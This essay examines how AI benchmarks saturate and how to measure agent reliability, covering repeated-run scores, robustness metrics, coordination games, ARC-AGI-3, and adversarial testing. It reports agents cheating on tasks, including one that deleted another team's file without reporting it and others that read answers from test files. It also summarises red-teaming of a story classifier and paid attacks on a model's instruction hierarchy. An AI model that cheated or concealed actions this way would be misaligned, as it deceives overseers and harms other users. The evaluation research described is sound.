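| Model | Single attempt | pass^4 if failures were random | Actual pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
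|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 83.5% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76.1% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

Family pass^4, the stricter score, separates some models that the single-attempt score can't. On single attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points, which is about the same as the combined margin of error, assuming the two scores are independent. On family pass^4 it leads by 11.9 points, with a combined margin of about 7.7. This supports the claim that a benchmark can still rank models after their accuracy scores have bunched together.

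However, inconsistency explains little of the leader's drop from 97.8% to 92.4%. Its pass^4 on individual questions was 97.5%, so it nearly always failed the same dozen or so questions and got the others right every time. Those questions are spread over about ten families, and a family counts as failed if the model gets even one of its questions wrong. The developer would have learned almost as much from a list of the failed questions as from the repeated runs. Repetition mattered more for other models. On average across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

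An all-or-nothing score also sounds worse than it is without a human comparison. Four people answered each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%, even though Kelly and colleagues had already dropped any question that fewer than three of the four people got right. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on the same questions was 95.6%. Four people answering once is not the same as one person answering four times, but the comparison suggests that a score of 85.8% across 16 answers does not indicate worse-than-human reliability. That score also doesn't estimate reliability in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

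### Robustness scores can saturate too

In February 2026, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, proposed a broader framework for agent reliability that covers consistency between runs, how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, robustness to changes in the input, and safety. The CORE-Bench researchers took their consistency and confidence measures from this framework. According to Kelly and colleagues, Rabanser's team found that consistency and robustness had improved more slowly than accuracy on agent benchmarks, which suggests that there is more left to measure in those two areas.

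On one benchmark, though, most agents' robustness scores are close to the maximum. τ-bench tests customer-service agents that talk to simulated customers and use software tools, for example to change airline bookings. Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* compares the usual accuracy of 13 agents with their accuracy after faults, structural changes and rewording of the prompt. Out of a maximum of 1, 12 of the 13 agents score at least 0.91. Nine have a perfect score for structural changes and seven for faults. Rewording separates the agents more, since only one has a perfect score and the others range from 0.74 to 0.98.

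These scores measure how much of its accuracy an agent keeps, however little it had to begin with. One agent solves 44.6% of the tasks but scores 0.98 for robustness, while the most accurate agent solves 83.1% and scores 0.94. An agent that did nothing would presumably get a perfect robustness score, since changing the input would not affect it, and its accuracy might still look plausible. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the original airline tasks. Some of those tasks involve impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader accepted an empty response as a correct refusal.

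An additional measure can therefore saturate while agents still fail more than half of the tasks. Evaluators should report it next to accuracy, because a high value alone is not evidence of the robustness that matters for release.

### Passes that agents get by cheating

A pass is also misleading if the agent satisfied the grader without doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.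 A grader that checked only the free space would have counted this as a success.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two agents with the same pass rate could therefore differ greatly in how many tasks they passed without cheating. But subtracting these rates would not correct another benchmark's scores, because the opportunities and incentives to cheat differ between sets of tasks.

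Correcting a particular benchmark requires auditing its own logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports such an audit of 22 models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Well over a third of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Without those passes, the average success rate fell from about two-fifths to about a quarter. Some of this may depend on how cheating is defined, since the basic instructions did not forbid searching the internet. Explicit bans greatly reduced cheating, but several models still cheated under the harshest instructions.

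Earlier audits of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench had found far less cheating, and one by the US standards agency NIST found it in only 0.3% of logs. Differences in models and prompts may explain part of the gap, but the results also depend on what the auditors look for. The CORE-Bench researchers acknowledge that they had to specify in advance which behaviours to search for, that some problems showed up only in particular runs, and that people had to check the language model's verdicts. They plan to keep correcting both of their task sets as they find new faults. An audit that finds no cheating is useful evidence that the passes were genuine, but it can't establish that all of them were.

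### Situations the suite never contained

None of these measures adds a new situation to the suite, which is a serious objection when the goal is to measure robustness. Suppose a cooking agent freezes whenever two pots finish cooking at the same moment, and no test includes that situation. The agent could still pass every Overcooked test in every run, working quickly and playing sensibly throughout. Its pass^k would be 1 for any *k*, and nobody reading its logs would see the problem.

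Extra measurement can slightly reduce this problem. Repeated runs sometimes reach new states because the agent or its partner acts differently each time, but these states are seldom far from the starting set-up. A careful reader can also get ideas for new tests from the logs. For example, someone who notices that an agent passed only because its partner happened to step aside can write a test in which the partner stays put. But checking whether the agent can handle that case still depends on someone writing the new test.

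The CORE-Bench study offers a rough check on how much the objection matters in practice. Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 38 of the 39 repaired tasks and all 19 of the tasks from mostly new fields. The agent then worked on the 20 papers in the experiment with people, using the same model and setting, and evaluators had to step in during 6 of the 25 sessions. The comparison is imperfect because the agent had instructions to stop and ask for help after two or three failed attempts at the same error, and because nobody matched the published result for two of the papers, which may not be reproducible. Even so, an evaluator who had seen only the scores of 97% and 100% would probably not have expected the agent to need help in about a quarter of its sessions, and rescoring the 39 tasks could not have revealed this.

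Making small variations on existing tests is an easier way to get new situations, and the variations sometimes find failures that the originals miss. In one family of four questions from *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three questions had only 11 failures in 324 attempts combined, so an evaluator who used just those three would have concluded that the models had mastered this kind of problem.

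But the variants, the tasks from new fields and the 20 papers are all new test items. The researchers saved a good deal of work by reusing the format of the old tests, much of the grading and the habit of reading logs, but people still had to find or write the new situations.

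## The case for having people write harder tests

Evaluators can also spend the extra human effort on writing tests for the missing situations. People who know a task know which situations matter in it, and on this view the first suites used only the easiest ones. Knott and colleagues left ambiguous situations out of their Overcooked suite for simplicity, since the remaining tests were hard enough for the agents of 2021. They wrote that evaluators might have to add them back as agents became more robust.

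### Tests with several acceptable responses

Knott and colleagues gave the example of a variation on the test in which a pot needs an onion and the partner is already holding a dish. If the partner's hands are empty instead, the soup still needs an onion and a dish, but either cook could fetch either one, so the agent's better choice depends on the partner's habits. They suggested that evaluators could identify a few reasonable behaviours and pass the agent if it does any of them.

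They didn't specify who should decide what is reasonable. The designers are a poor choice, because they know how their own agents tend to play. Ten people who have played the game but never seen the agents would be better, provided they give their verdicts separately and before any agent takes the test. Suppose they judge four things the agent might do within the time limit, and the agent then does them this often in 50 runs:

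| Behaviour | Judges who accept it | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches an onion and puts it in the pot | 10 of 10 | 20 |
| Fetches a dish | 9 of 10 | 15 |
| Waits to see what the partner fetches, then fetches the other | 4 of 10 | 15 |
| Stands still throughout | 0 of 10 | 0 |

If a behaviour counts as a pass when most judges accept it, the agent passes 35 of the 50 runs, or 70%. But two more votes for waiting would raise the score to 100%, and ten judges are too few to settle such a close question. With four votes in ten, the share of all players who accept waiting could be anywhere from about 15% to 70%. The score is steadier if each run earns the share of judges who accept what the agent did. It is then (20 × 1 + 15 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.4) / 50, or 79%, and the same two votes would raise it only to 85%. If there is no behaviour that every judge accepts, the evaluator can divide by the share for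 the most popular one, so that a perfect agent still scores 100%.

Neither method works well for an even split. If five judges accept only the onion and the other five accept only the dish, the agent gets half credit for either. The judges are probably imagining different partners. The evaluator would do better to write two tests, one with a partner who always fetches dishes and one with a partner who always fetches onions, and to let the agent watch the partner for a while first.

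Accepting more responses also makes a test easier to pass by luck. Evaluators should run a random agent on every test of this kind, as with Ruhdorfer's agent tests, and publish its score. Ambiguous situations would make the suite cover more of the game but wouldn't necessarily make it harder.

Sometimes an evaluator can test a system without deciding on a right answer. CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, includes two kinds of test that compare a program's outputs with each other. In one, the evaluator makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing a place name in a customer's message to an airline, and checks that the program rates the message as equally positive or negative. In the other, the evaluator makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding an insult, and checks that the rating doesn't become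 more positive. In Overcooked, an evaluator could move an irrelevant onion one tile along the counter and check that the agent makes the same choice.

CheckList also has people list the abilities a program needs before they write tests for each one, much as Knott and colleagues brainstormed situations. In one of Ribeiro's studies, people who used the method wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't. That supports the idea that people can still find many more bugs if they write tests systematically.

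### Why researchers replaced Overcooked

Overcooked did get harder tests, but from researchers who were asking a different question. They were studying zero-shot coordination, or how well agents work with strangers. Measuring it with people takes many volunteers, so researchers usually have agents stand in for the strangers. They train *n* agents with the same method but different random seeds, then pair each agent with a copy of itself and with each of the others. If *J*(*i*, *j*) is the average reward when agent *i* plays in the first position and agent *j* in the second, then:

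self-play score = (sum of *J*(*i*, *i*) over all agents) / *n*

cross-play score = (sum of *J*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

With ten agents, the self-play score averages 10 pairings and the cross-play score averages 90. If a method's own agents can't cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with people. But agents that cooperate with each other may still fail with people, because agents that share a training method may share habits that a person wouldn't have.

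In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated why agents in Overcooked often scored so much lower in cross-play than in self-play. The agents might have settled on incompatible conventions, like drivers from countries that use different sides of the road. Or a new partner might move a little differently and put the kitchen into states the agent had never seen.

They illustrate the second explanation with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, odd for one animal and even for the other, and Bob must name the animal. Every button reveals the animal, so Alice and Bob don't need to agree on anything. But agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs for the button its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every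 partner.

Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the problem in Overcooked was of this kind by training ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with varied starting states. They repeatedly had the second group play each other, saved every tenth state, and began practice games from the saved states. Each agent still practised only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention. Varying the starting states raised the cross-play score from 59 to 140 on *Counter Circuit*, one of the 2019 layouts. On *Forced Coordination*, it shrank the gap between self-play and cross-play from 61 points to 8. Two other layouts had almost no gap to begin with.

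Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states caused most of the failures with new partners. The evidence is strong for *Forced Coordination* but weaker elsewhere, because gaps of 44 points on *Counter Circuit* and 71 on *Coordination Ring* remained. The saved states also came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test, so the agents had practised in the kinds of kitchen those partners create. That is more help than they would have with a stranger.

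The researchers decided that Overcooked was unsuitable for measuring coordination, since agents could do well with new partners merely by being used to more states. But the 2021 state tests are designed to measure trouble with unfamiliar states. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll's team had put online, leaving plates on several counters made the agents stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. This seems a good reason to keep the old kitchens for testing robustness. Some researchers still use them for other purposes too. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played the original game with newly trained agents.

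### What Overcooked V2 added

In the replacement, Overcooked V2, the cooks depend on each other for information. Each cook sees only nearby tiles. The kitchen has several ingredients and recipes, and the game picks a recipe at random at the start and, in some versions, again after each correct delivery. A display shows the current recipe, but in the hardest layouts only one cook can see it. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one can lose 20, so two cooks who misunderstand each other may finish with a negative score.

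The hard layouts come in three kinds, each with a simple and a more complex version. In *Grounded Coordination*, pressing a button reveals the recipe for a short time and deducts 5 points. In *Test-Time Protocol Formation*, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether a delivery was correct and can use this to work out a code as they play. In *Demo Cook*, they have neither the button nor this feedback. The cook who knows the recipe has to start making the dish, and the other has to infer the recipe from what goes into the pot.

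Agents trained in self-play did well with their own copies by developing private codes, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Partners with a different code stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. On the simple *Test-Time* layout, these agents averaged 145 points in self-play and −81 in cross-play. Varying the starting states hardly helped (161 and −55), because an agent can encounter an onion on the middle counter without learning what its partner uses it to signal.

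Gessler and colleagues also tried two methods designed for playing with new partners. *Other-play* shuffles interchangeable features of the game during training, here the ingredients, so that agents can't rely on arbitrary choices among them. *Fictitious co-play* trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. Both often improved cross-play scores, but these stayed far below the scores of ordinary self-play. Both methods teach agents a fixed way of playing, whereas the *Test-Time* layouts require them to adjust their code to the partner during the game. Gessler and colleagues concluded that this would take fundamentally new methods.

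### Language models that write the players

Twenty months later, general-purpose language models did well on all six layouts without a new training method. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model a written description of the game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The model could run its program with a copy of itself, study the results and revise the code, but it had no access to the internet or the game's source code. They told the model that its program would have to play with independently written partners, none of which it could try out. The finished program played without further help from the model. They did this six times for each model, wording the instructions differently each time, and then paired the six programs with each other.

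The table compares the two strongest models with the best earlier method on each layout. The main figures are cross-play scores, with self-play in brackets.

| Layout | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 (170) | 191 (198) | 196 (200) |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 (162) | 211 (213) | 203 (212) |
| Grounded Simple | 46 (64) | 137 (138) | 134 (134) |
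| Grounded Ring | 83 (82) | 150 (152) | 130 (158) |
| Test-Time Simple | 7 (4) | 155 (161) | 172 (174) |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 (95) | 177 (214) | 218 (231) |

The largest improvement was on *Test-Time Wide*, where the best cross-play score rose from 23 to 218. Five of the other seven models tested, including some weaker ones such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also beat every earlier method on all six layouts. GPT-5.6 Luna fell short of an earlier method on two layouts, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell short on one.

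The programs adjust to their partners during the game, as these layouts require. In one by Claude Fable 5.1, the cook considers 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates its beliefs as the signals change around deliveries. In one by GPT-6 Astra, the cook who knows the recipe leaves a marker on the counter, watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot, and reuses the markers that worked. If the partner does nothing, the cook tries a different marker.

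Chirra and colleagues found a similar improvement in Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players privately look at hidden cards, move them and leave hints to gather each colour into a connected group. In a version with nine cards and imperfect memory, the best earlier method scored 0.3 in cross-play, and Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 6.9. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7, though in only 25 games. With 16 cards, the earlier method scored 0 and the two strongest models both scored 8.0. The margin was smaller in the nine-card version with perfect memory, where other-play had reached 4.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 there, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.7.

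### Could the models have known the answers?

A language model may have read about Overcooked V2 during training, an advantage that agents trained from scratch don't have. Chirra and colleagues therefore asked four models to name the six layouts, draw them and explain how to coordinate in each. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but no model drew a layout exactly right. GPT-6 Astra's programs still beat every earlier method, so remembering the benchmark probably isn't the main reason for its success. The check isn't conclusive, because a model may have absorbed useful information that it can't state when asked.

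The researchers also designed two new layouts with more open-ended problems. On *Block Grid*, the four models they tested scored 45 to 69 in cross-play, against 31 for agents trained in ordinary self-play. On *Pipeline Cook*, the models scored 59 to 77, against 36. These results are harder to attribute to memory. The models also have room to improve, because the self-play agents scored 90 on *Block Grid* when paired with their own copies, well above what the models' programs scored there with any partner.

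Some gaps remain on the original six layouts too. GPT-6 Astra's programs lost 37 points on *Test-Time Wide* when they played with each other instead of with copies of themselves, and Claude Fable 5.1's lost 28 points on *Grounded Ring*. In the card game Hanabi, the models' programs still trailed specialised methods in cross-play.

The partners in cross-play may also be less independent than they seem. Six programs written by one model have the same author in a sense, and different models are trained on much of the same text, so their programs may treat the same signals as natural. Programs by different models worked well together, usually best when both models were strong. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may help, and point out that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. That is a fair reply if the programs interpret actions as people do, but the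 experiments included no live human partners.

Overcooked V2 doesn't replace the 2021 unit tests, because researchers score it by average reward and designed its hard layouts to test communication. Nobody appears to have published results for current agents on the 2021 tests, so we don't know whether they are saturated. Finding out should take little work, because the tests are public and a language model could presumably write a program for the old kitchens in a couple of hours.

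### How long harder tests last

The main objection to writing harder tests is that agents soon pass those too. Overcooked V2 appeared in March 2025, and by the end of November 2026 the best cross-play score on each of the six layouts was between 88% and 99% of the highest self-play score by any method. Agents that haven't trained together may be unable to close some of the remaining gap, since a pair with a private code can avoid the penalty for pressing the button.

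The change also came quickly. According to Chirra and colleagues, a study earlier in 2026 with models such as GPT-5.2 found that programs written by language models coordinated poorly even in simple tasks. Those models had only one attempt at each program, but that explains only part of the difference, because GPT-6 Astra still beat the best conventionally trained agents in nine of ten games and layouts when it had a single attempt.

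ARC-AGI-3 took far more human work to build and, by one measure, lasted less than six months. It is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the agent has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it on 25 March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the foundation set up its own game studio, where developers proposed each game, built a prototype and revised it after trials with people. Thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. The developers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with half the code of two separate solutions. They also checked that a million random moves would not win any level after the first, which would have exposed the easiest Overcooked tests.

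A score of 100% means completing every level in no more moves than a typical person needs on a first attempt. To set that standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, paying them $115 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each game they completed. People could solve all the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI score was 0.51% at launch and had risen only to 7.78% by July.

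These scores came from the foundation's standard set-up, which discards a model's reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argued that this held OpenAI's models back. The company's adapted set-up retained the model's reasoning between moves and summarised older material when the record grew too long. ARC Prize replied that a single standard set-up keeps comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

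Zeng and colleagues went further in adapting the set-up by having models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The models scored about 99% on the public games. This is weaker evidence than a score on the private games, because developers can study the public ones and because the researchers reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

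Models solved the private games soon afterwards, at least with the adapted set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in early September, reported that the model scored 99.9% with the adapted set-up and 62.7% with the standard one. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% in November, again only with an adapted set-up. Its standard score was 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% with the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", published the same month.

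ARC-AGI-3 is therefore saturated in one set-up but still has failures to study in the other. The standard set-up is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the adapted one seems more relevant to robustness, since a company that releases an agent will normally let it remember what it was doing.

The foundation's earlier benchmarks lasted longer. It considers ARC-AGI-1 to have been useful from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on it in the foundation's annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Some of this progress may reflect training on similar puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours without having been told it. The foundation concluded that private test items need to differ in kind from the public examples.

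How much a test's short useful life matters depends partly on the work and money needed to make it. An Overcooked V2 layout is a few lines of text that mark the walls, pots and counters, so 20 months of use easily justifies the effort. A similarly short life would be harder to justify for ARC-AGI-3, which used a studio and hundreds of paid players.

It also depends on whether the writers try to predict what agents will find difficult. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even agents able to solve its games would need many more moves than people. But with the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. Someone writing robustness tests for a cooking agent doesn't have to make that prediction, because it's worth testing how an agent handles a partner who walks away while they're making soup, even if most agents already cope.

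## The case for having people hunt for failures and scoring their effort

A fixed test suite can't measure improvement beyond a score of 100%, however hard its tests are. Some researchers therefore measure how much work it takes people to make an agent fail. A tester who finds a failure in five minutes today might need an hour with next year's agent and a week with the one after that, so the score can keep rising long after agents pass every test in a fixed suite.

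Knott and colleagues played with their trained agents and informally tried to make them fail. An evaluator who does the same, but also records the hours spent and the number of failures, can turn the results into a score.

### Writing items that fool a model

The method grew out of research on language. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a statement, and decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. By 2019 the best models scored about 90% on the standard tests, partly by using accidental clues in the wording. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues built a harder test by *adversarial data collection*, in which people write items that a particular model gets wrong.

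A paid writer received a passage and one of the three answers, and tried to write a statement that made that answer correct but led the model to choose another. The writer saw the model's response immediately and could try again if the model was right, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. When the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third broke any tie. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new material and started another round with new passages.

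One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The checkers agreed that this was definitely correct, but the model had answered "neither".

| Round | Passages | Items with a confirmed model error | Average attempts | Average seconds per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
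| 2 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | Wikipedia only | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 |
| 3 | All sources | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |

Nie and colleagues suggested measuring a model's quality by its error rate and by the number of attempts and the time writers need to fool it. They added that comparing error rates assumes equally good writers and equally difficult passages. The later models were clearly harder to fool, but the table doesn't show how much harder. The limit on attempts doubled after the first round, which by itself allows a higher average number of attempts. Pay also went up each round, so writers may have tried harder against the later models. The time per error rose only once, between the first two rounds.

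The checking mattered more as the models improved. The checkers confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in the first round but only about half in the later rounds. Without them, the second-round model would have seemed to fail twice as often as it did.

### What became of Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Nie and colleagues wanted the rounds to continue indefinitely, so that the test would get harder as models improved. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a website for running such rounds on four language tasks. Its main score was the share of all submitted items on which the model was wrong and other people confirmed the error. The score ranged from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech detection, but the models and interfaces differed too much to compare the tasks.

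Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that items were expensive, at about $1 each for Adversarial NLI against 50 to 64 cents for two ordinary inference datasets, and they expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool. They recommended using several models at once, because writers might concentrate on the quirks of a single model. They also accepted that scores on a changing benchmark are hard to compare, but replied that translation researchers already live with this in their yearly contests. This is a large concession, since the score is meant to show whether models are improving. Their advice to keep testing on the old rounds helps, but those rounds are fixed tests and can also saturate.

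The project has since moved to MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and a notice on Facebook Research's *Dynabench* page directs users there. MLCommons' undated *Data-centric ML* page still lists finding a sustainable way to fund the research among the group's aims. A benchmark that needs people in every round needs continued funding, whereas a finished suite costs little to keep online.

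Researchers now use Adversarial NLI as an ordinary fixed test, and it has been slow to saturate. The best model in the 2019 paper scored 55% across the three rounds. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reported that even the largest models it covered scored no higher than 70%. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported 71.4% for GPT-4o, 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, the last on a subset of the items. They didn't test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may score higher.

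The items also seem harder to guess from leftover clues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, models that answer without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, a standard inference test, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. However, some of the remaining errors may not be real mistakes. *Lost in Inference* examined related tests in which 100 people had answered each item, and found that some errors were on items where people disagreed. On MNLI, a few models gained more than ten points when the majority's answer counted as correct.

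### Whether the rounds keep helping

Retraining on the failures people find should make the next ones harder to find, but this may have a limit. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that the process can stall after three rounds.

Suppose the first model gets a fraction ε of all items wrong, and people find exactly those errors. The second model trains on a mixture that is half ordinary items and half the first model's errors. If it gets at most ε of this mixture wrong, it gets at most 2ε of the first model's errors wrong. Both models are then wrong together on at most 2ε² of all items, which is 0.5% when ε is 5%. If the researchers train a third model in the same way and take a majority vote, the vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong, so its error rate is also on the order of ε².

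Further rounds may not improve on this, because each round's errors become a smaller part of the mixture. After 20 rounds, an even mixture contains less than 5% from any one round, so a model with a 5% error rate could have forgotten everything from one of them. Later rounds also contain more and more mislabelled items, because a model that answers such an item correctly appears to fail it, and a search for failures keeps finding them.

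This proof concerns the worst case, and an experiment with many more rounds was more encouraging. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on just ten passages. One group of writers faced a model that the researchers updated after every round, another faced a model that stayed the same, and a third wrote without a model. On a separate test written by experts, a model trained on the first group's items made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the third group's. For the first four rounds, however, the third group's items were better for training.

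The experiment also suggests a way to score effort fairly, which is to test writers against an unchanged model as well as the updated one. Writers fooled the unchanged model at a roughly constant rate, while their success against the updated model fell. The steady rate makes it unlikely that the fall came from writers getting bored, which a study of the updated model alone could not have ruled out. The rate against the unchanged model still varied somewhat from round to round, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to differences in skill between the writers who took part.

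### Turning effort into a score

The simplest score for how hard an agent is to break is the *time to failure*, which is the testers' total working time divided by the number of failures they find. Evaluators can measure it without retraining the agent.

Suppose testers spend 60 hours on a cooking agent and find 12 failures, or one per 5 hours. After the developers improve it, the testers spend another 60 hours and find 3, or one per 20 hours. The agent seems to have become four times as hard to break, but the counts are small. If failures turn up independently and at a steady rate, the 95% range is about 3 to 10 hours per failure for the old agent and 7 to 97 for the new one. The improvement is probably real, because two equally robust agents would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 only about 3.5% of the time. But its size is uncertain, with a 95% range for the true ratio of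 just over 1 to about 22.

If the testers find nothing in 60 hours, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the time to failure is at least 20 hours (60/3, by the rule of three). Raising that lower bound to 200 hours would take 600 hours of testing without a failure.

The testing budget limits how high the effort score can go. The evaluator can raise this limit by paying for more hours, without having to think of harder tests. But if testers find no failures in either of two agents before the budget runs out, the agents tie, just as they would if both scored 100% on a fixed suite.

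### Time to failure for a story filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured time to failure for a system that filters sentences. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The classifier failed when it accepted such a sentence. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, hired contractors to find failures and trained new classifiers on them. Some contractors had a tool that helped them edit their examples.

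| Classifier | Injuries missed in the fixed test | Minutes per failure, no tool | Minutes per failure, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 2,447 | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After all training | 2 of 2,447 | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

The brackets give 95% ranges. These results are good evidence that measuring the effort needed to find failures can reveal improvement after a fixed test no longer does. To build the fixed test, Ziegler and colleagues had people label about 100,000 randomly drawn examples, but the test still couldn't separate the two classifiers. The contractors needed about twice as long to make the trained one fail, with or without the tool.

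The original classifier could have become harder to break by rejecting almost everything. The researchers prevented this by setting each classifier to be as strict as possible without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories, as judged by human raters. Both classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless examples. A cooking agent needs a similar check, because it could avoid picking up the wrong object by standing still.

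In the main comparison, which used the tool, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier each day without revealing which one. They gave each classifier about the same amount of the contractors' time, and other contractors confirmed that each example described an injury.

However, the trained classifier had learned from failures that contractors found with the same tool. The longer time needed to find its failures therefore shows resistance to a familiar kind of search, and a different kind might have broken it sooner. Ziegler and colleagues had some evidence of this. The contractors' examples against the trained classifier were often borderline, but the researchers found more serious failures when they used the tool, partly because they searched differently.

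### Paid testers against a language model

A larger and more recent test counted attempts instead of minutes. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. For example, if a company using the model tells it to reply only in a certain format, the model should do so even if a user asks for something else.

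The researchers hired 127 remote workers to make the model break the ranking and let them revise their attempts in response to its behavior. Each worker received ten combinations of a system and a task type. The three systems were the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its answers.

| System | Tasks | Success rate | Average attempts per task | Attempts per success | Published success rate per attempt |
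|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 36.2% | 32.8 | 91 | 0.015 |
| Trained model | 265 | 11.7% | 52.4 | 448 | 0.004 |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 7.1% | 43.1 | 607 | 0.002 |

The "attempts per success" column divides the average number of attempts by the success rate. By that measure, the trained model was about five times as hard to break as the original, compared with three times by success rate alone. The monitor's benefit is less certain, because the drop from 11.7% to 7.1% could be chance and the testers also made fewer attempts per task.

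The same trained model scored 100% on one of OpenAI's fixed tests of a related ability, up from 44% before training. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different, but a developer who relied on that test would have seen no failures left to fix.

Guo and colleagues don't define the rate in the last column. Dividing the success rate by the average number of attempts would give 0.011 for the original model and 0.002 for the trained one, which doesn't match the column. They may have calculated a rate for each task and averaged them. If one tester succeeds on the tenth attempt and another gives up after 90, pooling their attempts gives one success in 100, or 0.01, but averaging their separate rates of 0.1 and 0 gives 0.05. Anyone who publishes a per-attempt rate should specify the formula, because the choice can change the result severalfold.

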